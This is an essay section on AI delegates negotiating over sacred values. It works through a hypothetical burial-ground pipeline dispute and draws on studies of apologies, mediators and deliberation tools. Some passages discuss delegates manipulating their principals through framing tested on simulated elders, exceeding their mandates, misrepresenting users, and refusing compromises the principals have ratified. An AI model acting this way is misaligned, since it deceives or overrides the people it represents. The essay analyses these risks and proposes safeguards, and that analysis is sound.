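If a concession works only because the giver sacrifices something, a gesture that involves no sacrifice should have no effect. Dehghani, Carnevale and Gratch (2014), in *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation*, tested a gesture that involves almost none, a drawing of a face. Participants imagined that an earthquake had cut off their town and that they had to divide medicine, water, food and money with another family. Both families had a sick baby. The opponent was a computer program that made the same grudging offers to everyone, but three times during the talks it showed some participants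 an angry face and others a sad one.

Before bargaining, participants said how they felt about giving up the medicine. Those who answered that it should not happen "no matter how great the benefits" counted as holding it sacred. In the first experiment, 44% of the 332 American online workers held it sacred. The second experiment added a neutral face, and its 72 student participants answered the question for all four kinds of item. Most held the medicine sacred, and none held the money sacred.

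The researchers measured a concession as the drop in a participant's demand from the first offer to the last. There were three items of each kind, so the largest possible concession was 3.

| Opponent's face | First experiment, medicine sacred | First experiment, medicine not sacred | Second experiment, sacred items | Second experiment, other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
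| Neutral | Not tested | Not tested | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Angry | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

In the first experiment, people who held the medicine sacred conceded more to the sad face than to the angry one (*p* = 0.011), while the others tended to concede more to the angry face (*p* = 0.058). In the second experiment, sadness seemed to have more effect than anger. On sacred items, the sad face raised the average concession by 0.40 compared with the neutral face, though the evidence was borderline (*p* = 0.055). The angry face lowered it by 0.08, which could easily be chance.

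The instructions described the opponent as the other family and did not mention a computer. Dehghani and colleagues don't report whether participants believed they were dealing with people. In a follow-up, *Effects of Moral Concerns on Negotiations* (2014), Kim, Dehghani and colleagues again did not tell participants that the opponent was artificial, and added delays of three to eight seconds to make it seem human. The 133 people they analysed showed the same pattern (*p* = 0.04). The sad face seemed to work mainly on those who cared most about harm and fairness, although the comparison with everyone else was inconclusive.

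These results count against the claim that whoever makes a concession has to give something up. The program gave up nothing by showing a sad face, yet people yielded a little on something they had just said nobody should give up. Dehghani and colleagues speculate that symbolic offers work because they express sympathy.

The results don't count against the claim about standing, because participants had reason to think that the sad face reflected the feelings of a frightened family. Some of them also cared whose family it was. Kim and colleagues told participants that it was either their boss's or a co-worker's, and people who put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity conceded more when it was the boss's. A better test would be to tell half the participants that a program was bargaining for a real family and showing the sad face on its own initiative.

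Bargaining over penicillin also differs greatly from bargaining over a burial ground. Participants had been attached to the medicine for only a few minutes, and a sad face is not the same as an apology. Giving penicillin to another sick baby is closer to a tragic trade-off than a taboo one, so people may have found it easier than selling something sacred. But some participants in the first experiment read that both babies had only minor colds, and this made no detectable difference to how they bargained.

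### What an AI label does to an apology

*Chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, begins its case against machine apologies with twelve features that the philosopher Nick Smith found in the weightiest kind of apology.

The elements of an apology include regret, a commitment to reform, and standing, which means that the person apologising is responsible for the wrong. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots lack the beliefs, intentions and lasting relationships that a serious apology needs. On their view, a chatbot's apology is worth little more than a bank's recorded message apologising for the delay.

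Even if chatbots had beliefs and intentions, a delegate would lack standing to apologise in its own name, because the company, not the delegate, damaged the graves. The same is true of the company's lawyer. Either could still deliver the company's apology. The practical question is whether the community would think less of the apology because it came through software.

Most experiments on this test how people react when they learn that AI helped to write a message. *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Glikson and Asscher, 2023) reports three studies of a conflict at work, which found that using AI tools made an apology seem less authentic and made people less willing to forgive. Admitting the use of AI did not help. But using only one of the three available tools did not make the apology seem less authentic.

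Companies seem to face the same problem. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) describes an experiment by Lim and colleagues in which an invented company apologised for a data breach. Participants found the apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, if the company had produced it with ChatGPT's help. The 464 participants in *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* also found apologies attributed to AI less sincere than those attributed to humans.

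Research on empathy shows the effect of the label alone most clearly. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received replies written by AI. Participants who were told that a human had written the reply rated it as more empathic and supportive than those who were told it came from AI.

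Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, reports that in one of these studies, replies labelled as human were rated 0.34 standard deviations higher than replies labelled as AI. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reply with the human label would score higher than one with the AI label about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Zhao's replication, an unreviewed class project that analysed data from 272 people, found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations, or about 63%.

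Other work found a smaller effect. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate advice for someone facing a break-up. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, average ratings were 0.04 to 0.22 points lower on a five-point scale when the advice was labelled as AI-written rather than human-written, and none of these differences met the researchers' standard for statistical significance. The real author mattered more. Whatever the label, people rated the overall quality of advice 0.44 points higher when an AI had written it than when a human had.

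The studies may disagree partly because their tasks differed. Rubin and colleagues' participants received a reply about something that had happened to them, while those in the other study judged advice meant for somebody else. The burial-ground community would receive an apology for damage to its own graves, so the larger effect, from Rubin and colleagues, is probably the better guide. That effect is still modest, and it concerns empathy from a stranger who had not harmed the participant.

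Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, offer an explanation for the label's effect. They asked how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to send a particular message, each on a scale from 1 to 9. If the ratings are *w* and *c*, the message's value as evidence of warmth is

*w* / (*w* + *c*)

A score of 0.5 means the message gives no evidence of whether the sender is warm or cold. Suppose people give a handwritten apology ratings of 8 and 2, for a score of 0.8, and the same apology with an AI label ratings of 6 and 4, for a score of 0.6. The second apology still suggests warmth, but less strongly. Khadpe and colleagues found that an AI label made apologies weaker evidence of warmth and blame weaker evidence of coldness. So a delegate might make the company's apology seem less warm, but it might also soften the community's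 accusations.

A delegate could weaken an apology further by apologising too often. Magnus and colleagues note that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even when the complaint is unjustified. Szanton et al. (2025) point out that apologies can lose value where they are commonplace. If the company's delegate has already apologised for a late reply and a confusing map, its apology for the graves may sound just as routine.

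These studies only partly support premise 3. They show that people discount warm words when they think a machine wrote them, but not that people would reject a commitment the company made through a machine. A board that authorises its delegate to recognise the ground as the community's bears the consequences of that recognition, whether a person or an AI writes the message.

Recognition may therefore keep more of its value than an apology does when an AI delegate offers it. It can take the form of a signed document, and its value depends less on what the signatory feels. The research on empathy is consistent with this, because the human label mattered most for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. In Zhao's replication, the label's effect on how well participants felt understood was smaller and not statistically significant.

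### Whether the principals have to meet

In the 2007 experiments, a written description of the adversary's concession was enough, without a negotiator present. Konrad Adenauer made his acknowledgement to his own parliament. Human envoys also regularly convey promises and regrets for governments whose actions they had no part in. These examples suggest that principals can make symbolic concessions without meeting.

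The survey results don't show how negotiators find such a concession, though, because the researchers had already worked out which one might matter and written it into the deal. In a real negotiation, somebody has to discover it, and may do so in a meeting. A director who visits the valley may notice a broken headstone that nobody thought to put in a mandate.

Human envoys can notice such things too, and the choice of envoy can carry a message. If the company sends its chair, she gives up her time and risks an angry reception in front of the community. Sending an AI delegate that costs almost nothing to run shows no comparable effort. The delegate can still convey a valid offer, but the company loses one way to show that it takes the matter seriously.

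Meetings can also produce feelings that nobody planned. Dehghani and colleagues speculate that an effect like that of the sad face in their study influenced the Camp David talks of 1978, when President Jimmy Carter took the Israeli and Egyptian leaders to the battlefield cemetery at Gettysburg. Considerable concessions followed, although many other things could explain them.

But people who meet can also get angry. In the first earthquake experiment, participants who held the medicine sacred showed more anger towards the angry opponent than the others did. Mediators sometimes separate hostile parties for this reason. An AI delegate could also keep them apart, but any sorrow the parties might have shown each other would be lost.

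The effect of delegation depends on what kind of meeting it replaces, and the second earthquake experiment allows a rough estimate. If a delegate has the same effect as a neutral face, replacing an angry meeting with a delegate would raise the average concession on sacred items from 0.17 to 0.24, while replacing a sorrowful one would lower it from 0.64 to 0.24. Delegation would then reduce concessions overall unless angry meetings were more than about five times as common as sorrowful ones (0.40/0.077 ≈ 5.2). The experiment had so few participants that the true figure could be very different.

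### Leaving the act to the principal

The most promising reply to the argument is that a delegate can leave the concession to its principal. It can work out that an apology is needed, propose one, and let the company's chair deliver it. The delegate then needs no standing to apologize, and the principals can meet once there is an apology to give.

A delegate scored on material terms may never look for a concession with no material value. If the community's mandate leaves out the apology, for example, its delegate has no reason to ask for one.

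The company's delegate has a better reason to look for a symbolic concession. Without an apology there is no deal and the company gains nothing, while a tunnel at 42.5 brings it 12.5. Suppose the delegate thinks there is only a 10% chance that the community wants an apology, and that an apology would cost the company 4 in later claims for damages. The company would apologise only if the community agreed to the deal, so proposing an apology has an expected value of 0.1 × (12.5 − 4) = 0.85. Even a delegate that cares only about money should therefore propose one, if it considers the possibility and its mandate lets it raise the subject.

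An AI delegate may not consider making a symbolic concession. In the negotiations studied by Cosentino and colleagues, agents understood what the other side wanted but often failed to use this to get something in return. It might help to tell the delegate to ask, if the other side refuses a generous payment, whether anything other than money would make the deal acceptable.

The community may also see an apology bargained for by software as a tactic. It would have some reason to, especially if it could read in the record that the company's delegate had offered a fuller apology in exchange for a payment 5 lower. The delegates could avoid this by treating the apology as a condition of the deal and never trading its wording against the payment.

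Principals would be tempted to hide the software's part in a concession. Zhu and Molnar showed 647 people messages in four scenarios. Those who knew AI had written a message judged its sender much more negatively, while those told nothing about AI judged the sender almost as if a human had written the whole message. A later account from the University of Michigan describes two experiments with more than 1,300 people, which included an apology sent by email and again found that people judged senders more negatively when AI use was disclosed.

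Zhu and Molnar describe how a rational reader would judge a message of uncertain origin:

*I* = *p*<sub>H</sub>*I*<sub>H</sub> + *p*<sub>AI</sub>*I*<sub>AI</sub>

Here *I*<sub>H</sub> is the impression the sender would make if the reader knew a human had written the message, *I*<sub>AI</sub> is the impression if the reader knew AI had written it, and the *p*s are the probabilities of each origin. If the impressions are 6 and 4 and each origin is equally likely, the reader's impression should be 5. In the experiment, people stayed close to the human value unless told that AI had written the message. The community wouldn't be so trusting, because it would know that the company had been negotiating through software. If the company claimed that its chair had written the apology and the community later found the delegate's draft, the discovery could do more damage than labeling the apology honestly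 from the start.

The chair would be safer writing the apology herself. Glikson and Asscher's finding about limited use suggests that she could still get some AI help, for example with translation, without making the apology seem less authentic. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic, 2025) reports a study of 261 participants in which disclosing AI involvement reduced trust in the author most sharply in social and interpersonal writing. Readers said that using AI suggested a lack of sincerity and effort.

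Bargaining does not always spoil an apology, as Adenauer's negotiated statement showed. The community might accept that the delegates agreed on the need for an apology, as long as someone who answers for the company then makes it.

### The step that needs a person

At the burial ground, the delegates can do most of the work that leads up to the apology.

| Step | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Find out why the community refuses 55 | Either delegate |
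| Propose recognition and an apology | Either delegate, if its mandate covers more than money |
| Commit the company to both | The board, or a delegate the board has authorised |
| Apologise to the community | A person who answers for the company |
| Decide whether the apology is good enough | The elders |

The agreement could allow the company to start digging only after its chair has apologised at the ground and the elders have accepted. This would protect the community from a delegate that gave away the tunnel in return for a promise. It would also create a risk for the company, because the chair might apologise in public and the elders might then reject her apology.

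The delegates could reduce that risk by carrying drafts between the chair and the elders beforehand. The elders could object to a phrase that blamed a contractor, for example, and the chair could decide whether to drop it. A mediator might help her do so without losing face. But if her delegate rewrote the passage to satisfy the elders and she only read it out, the community would have good reason to wonder whether the apology was hers.

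## Getting a compromise accepted by the principal

Suppose a community's elders would refuse to allow a tunnel if they met the company's chair in person, even if the company offered recognition and an apology, because they have promised their people that nobody will dig there. In private, most of them could accept the tunnel. A delegate that negotiates a deal allowing it and brings the deal back to them has moderated their demand, and they may be glad it did. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI delegates and sacred values, so the evidence comes from human negotiators, mediators and discussion groups.

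### Conceding without looking weak

Some negotiators hold out because conceding would make them look weak. *Mediation as an aid to face saving in negotiation* (Pruitt and Johnson, 1970) studied this with 96 undergraduates. When a mediator suggested a settlement halfway between the two positions, the students made substantial concessions. They also conceded more under high time pressure and when the other negotiator had moved quickly towards agreement. Conceding tended to make them feel weak, but the mediator's intervention relieved that feeling, especially in students who were torn about conceding.

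If the community has publicly insisted on a payment of at least 50 for the tunnel and the company on at most 35, a mediator could suggest 42.5, which would let both back down without giving in to each other.

The effect may depend on when the mediator appears. *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior* (Johnson and Tullar, 1972) compared bargainers who expected different kinds of third-party intervention or none. Those with a strong need to save face were more conciliatory when they expected none. Both results could be true if people hold back concessions while they wait for a mediator and make them once the mediator has spoken.

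An AI delegate can't take the blame for a compromise as easily as a mediator can, because it works for one side. The elders could tell their people that the software had found the deal, but anyone could reply that the elders wrote its mandate and could have rejected the result. Blaming the company's delegate might work better, since nobody can shame or wear down a program that won't concede. Schwartz and Horowitz suggested something similar about the British politicians who were more willing to back down from an automated threat.

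Being accused of betraying the dead is also worse than being accused of looking weak. Pruitt and Johnson's students could split the difference, but a dispute over whether to dig a trench through the graves has no decent midpoint, because a mediator who proposed digging up half of them would insult everyone.

An AI mediator working for neither side could make the suggestion instead. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. A language model played the buyer, who wanted a refund, and the two sides also argued over bad reviews and apologies. Each pair had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator.

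| Mediator | Disputes that ended with someone walking away | Chances to intervene in which the mediator suggested a trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 47% | 38% |
| Human | 58% | 7% |
| None | 54% | – |

The differences in walking away could easily be due to chance. However, the sellers expressed less negative emotion after the AI mediator's messages, but not after the human mediators' messages.

The AI mediator's tendency to propose trade-offs could do harm in the valley. In one message, it suggested that the buyer post a brief apology in return for a corrected review and a 20% store credit. That was sensible in a dispute over a jersey, where the sellers had given an apology only about 15 of their 100 importance points. But offering the elders a warmer apology in return for a lower rent would turn the apology into a bargaining chip.

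### Trying out packages in private

Governments often explore deals through people they can disown. Konya and colleagues describe back channels in which officials take part unofficially or not at all. These talks give people more room to discuss difficult issues and can continue when formal channels have closed.

An AI delegate could serve as a back channel. It could put 20 combinations of route, payment and gesture to the company's delegate in an afternoon, without any elder having to say any of them aloud. If all 20 failed, the elders could truthfully say that they had proposed nothing.

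That protection lasts only while the exploration stays private. A delegate might be condemned for asking the price of the surface route even if it then turned the money down, as the hospital administrator was for thinking too long before saving Johnny. Software usually leaves a transcript of such exploration, unlike two envoys talking on a walk.

The elders are in an awkward position too. If they told the delegate to explore the surface route, they can't honestly deny having considered it. If they didn't, they can, but only because the delegate exceeded its mandate.

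Careful wording of the questions can avoid much of this. "What could you do to show respect for the ground?" is more likely to produce the apology than "What would you pay to dig through the graves?", which compares the dead with money. If the transcript contained only questions like the first, it would not embarrass anyone.

A neutral program could go further by hearing both sides separately. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) presents an AI mediator that holds simultaneous private talks with each negotiator before they meet, and tests it on people preparing for a conflict between roommates. In the valley, such a program could ask each side which packages it would accept and disclose only those on both lists. The company would have to list a tunnel with an apology itself before learning that the community could accept one. Neither side would have to make the painful statement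 first, which was the difficulty with the Israeli and Palestinian leaders.

The company could cheat by listing every package, even ones it would never honour, to see the community's whole list. The program would therefore have to bind the company to anything it lists. It would also have to keep secrets better than many current delegates do.

### From a taboo choice to a tragic one

Tetlock reported that people who are outraged by a taboo trade-off often go along with it when somebody presents it as tragic. At the burial ground, taking money to let the company dig beneath the dead is taboo. But if the community's wells were failing and the pipeline would replace them, the elders would have to choose between their duty to the dead and their duty to their children. Their people would never forgive a sale, but they might forgive a painful decision between those two duties.

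Describing the decision as a choice between the graves and the children is honest only if the elders can't protect both. The detour fails only because the company's best offer falls 10 short, so if a public water fund would cover the missing 10, the pipeline could go around the graves and still supply the villages. A delegate that knew about the fund and still told the elders to choose would be manipulating them.

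A delegate can also manipulate its principal with true statements. It might test ten descriptions of the tunnel on simulated elders and send the real elders the one that won approval most often. Their consent would then be weak evidence that the deal respects the dead. One safeguard is to give the elders a second description that lists only what the company will dig, what it will pay and what each payment is for. If they would approve the deal based on the delegate's description but not the plain one, the delegate has steered them.

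In one case from the peacebuilder dialogues, the participants reframed a demand themselves. Israeli participants had said that the other side must not justify the attack of 7 October 2023. When a small group of Israelis and Palestinians reviewed this demand, some objected that it would also stop anyone from explaining why the attack happened. The group agreed that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, while explaining it meant analysing its causes. The Israelis kept their prohibition, and the Palestinians could still talk about causes. Participants found the distinction useful enough to apply to other difficult subjects.

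### Programs that look for common ground

The best-known AI system for finding agreement is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member wrote an opinion in private. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the highest-ranked drafts. The members voted on these, criticised the winner in private and received revised versions.

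In one experiment with 75 groups, a randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a statement the others preferred to the AI's. The others chose the AI's statement 56% of the time. In further groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. Members' views also moved closer together, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions.

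These results provide little evidence about sacred values. Tessler and colleagues screened the questions to avoid provoking offensive comments, and the human mediators were ordinary participants with some training. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that people may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood its design and thought it more objective than it was.

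Later papers are less favourable to this approach. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, although they had not seen what such a system produces. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with the free discussion Habermas had in mind. In the valley, a program optimising for the most widely endorsed statement might choose "we all respect the dead", which the company could sign without moving its trench.

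It also matters how a program counts agreement. Suppose 1,000 households want the water and 95% of them support a statement in favour of the surface route, as do 20 of the community's 100 members. Overall support is 970 out of 1,100, or 88%. Konya and colleagues used a measure that protects small groups better:

*a*<sub>min</sub>(*s*) = the lowest share of any group that agrees with statement *s*

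Here it is 20%, so the statement fails.

Their project ran in four stages. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate online dialogues, in which they named their values, hopes and the "red lines" that nobody should cross. About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue. Participants wrote statements anonymously and voted on one another's. An algorithm selected the statements with support on every side, a language model condensed them, and human experts from both sides checked the wording before a final vote.

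The separate dialogues helped to build trust. Each of the three main red lines that one side set for the other was related to one the other side had set itself. Palestinians would not accept calls for forced displacement, for example, and Israelis had already ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians. The joint dialogue then produced five demands to world leaders, each supported by at least 90% of every group. Participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. The demands included a symbolic concession, recognition of both sides' trauma, alongside practical ones.

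Konya and colleagues had no comparison group, and they point out that people agree more easily on abstract statements than on specific ones. For example, people can recognise trauma without giving up Jerusalem or the right of return.

The Habermas Machine and the peacebuilders' software both mediate without representing a side. People can reject their drafts without consequence, so these tools are better evidence that AI can help people agree on wording than that a principal will accept a concession its delegate has already made.

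### When the principal rejects the deal

Ratification is an incomplete safeguard. If the delegate agrees to the surface route for 65, subject to the community's approval, the members can vote no and keep their graves, but they will know that the company tried to buy the burial ground and that their own delegate thought the price fair. In the 2007 survey experiments, merely reading about a payment made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. After such a vote, the community might no longer accept even the tunnel with an apology. This is an inference, since the experiments did not study later talks after a rejected deal.

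The company would also have a grievance, because it had made its best offer to an agent that seemed able to speak for the community. It might suspect that the vote was a trick to extract more concessions.

People can keep refusing money that their representatives won for the loss of a sacred place. In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million for the taking of the Black Hills. The Sioux tribes have declined the money because they want the land. The award came from a court, not a negotiation, but the case shows that a legal victory can settle little when it doesn't give people what they want.

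The opposite danger is that nobody checks what the delegate has done. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents submit opinions and rank statements for their users. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them an action that may have misrepresented them. Of the 91 users whose agents the platform hosted, only eight had revised an opinion.

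The other 83 may have been satisfied, but there are signs that the agents did not always reflect their users closely. Opinions the agents wrote from stored notes were more alike than those they wrote after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 such opinions began with the same phrase.

Silence is therefore poor evidence of consent, and a deal over the burial ground should take effect only if the community votes for it. The peacebuilders' final vote is a useful model because everyone voted on every statement and no AI took part in the count.

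### Dividing the authority

The community can avoid most failed ratifications by deciding in advance which matters its delegate may settle. One workable division looks like this.

| Matter | What the delegate may do | At the burial ground |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary terms | Trade them within set limits | Rent for the pasture, dates for the work |
| Terms that touch something sacred | Ask about them and draft wording, then refer them back | The tunnel, the recognition, the apology |
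| Anything the mandate doesn't mention | Refer it back | A fence across the mourners' path |
| Forbidden exchanges | Refuse to discuss them, and report that the company raised them | Any payment for the surface route |
| Acts that belong to the community | Nothing beyond carrying messages | Accepting the apology, deciding what the dead are owed |

The rule about unmentioned matters can protect the path even though nobody thought to list it, but only if the delegate recognises that a fence is a new matter and stops to ask. Current agents often fail to do this. Code like Liu's could guard against that failure by withholding every signature until the elders have seen the full terms.

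The delegate should report a forbidden offer to its principal even though it must not discuss the offer with the other side. An elder who first hears from a neighbour that the company offered 90 for the graves may wonder what else the delegate has kept quiet.

If the elders meet once a month and consider the tunnel, the recognition and the apology at separate meetings, the talks will last at least three months. They could consider all three at once, but then an objection to one phrase in the apology would delay the other two.

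If the delegate referred everything back, the community would also lose the leverage on price that a fixed minimum provides. It could keep that leverage by fixing the minimum payment and referring back only the sacred terms. The elders would then judge the apology without knowing the payment, which would also make it harder to accuse them of selling their forgiveness. But the delegate could not accept a lower payment in exchange for legal title to the ground. However, if the other side knows that the elders must consent, that can itself strengthen the delegate's bargaining position, as Putnam observed of ratification in general.

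### Compromises that consent cannot justify

Some deals would remain wrong even if both principals ratified them. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that people may accept many unjust compromises for the sake of peace, but must never make a "rotten" one. He defines a rotten compromise as an agreement that establishes or maintains a regime of cruelty and humiliation that treats people as less than human. One of his examples is the United States Constitution's accommodation of slavery.

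Unlike a sacred value, Margalit's prohibition doesn't depend on what the parties hold dear. The victims of a rotten compromise often have no part in negotiating it, so the parties' consent can't excuse it. When the states ratified the Constitution, for example, the people they enslaved had no vote.

The surface route would gravely wrong the community, but it wouldn't be a rotten compromise in Margalit's sense. A deal in which the government supplied a captive minority as forced labour for the tunnel would be rotten, and the delegate should refuse to negotiate it even if the elders and the company's board both wanted it.

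Training can work against such refusals. In *Learning to Negotiate*, the model gets a reward of zero, the lowest possible score, whenever a negotiation ends without agreement, no matter what the other side proposed. But a delegate that is too quick to call a compromise rotten would harden its principal's demands. If it treated any digging near the dead as inhuman, it would refuse the tunnel even after the elders had accepted the apology and voted for the deal.
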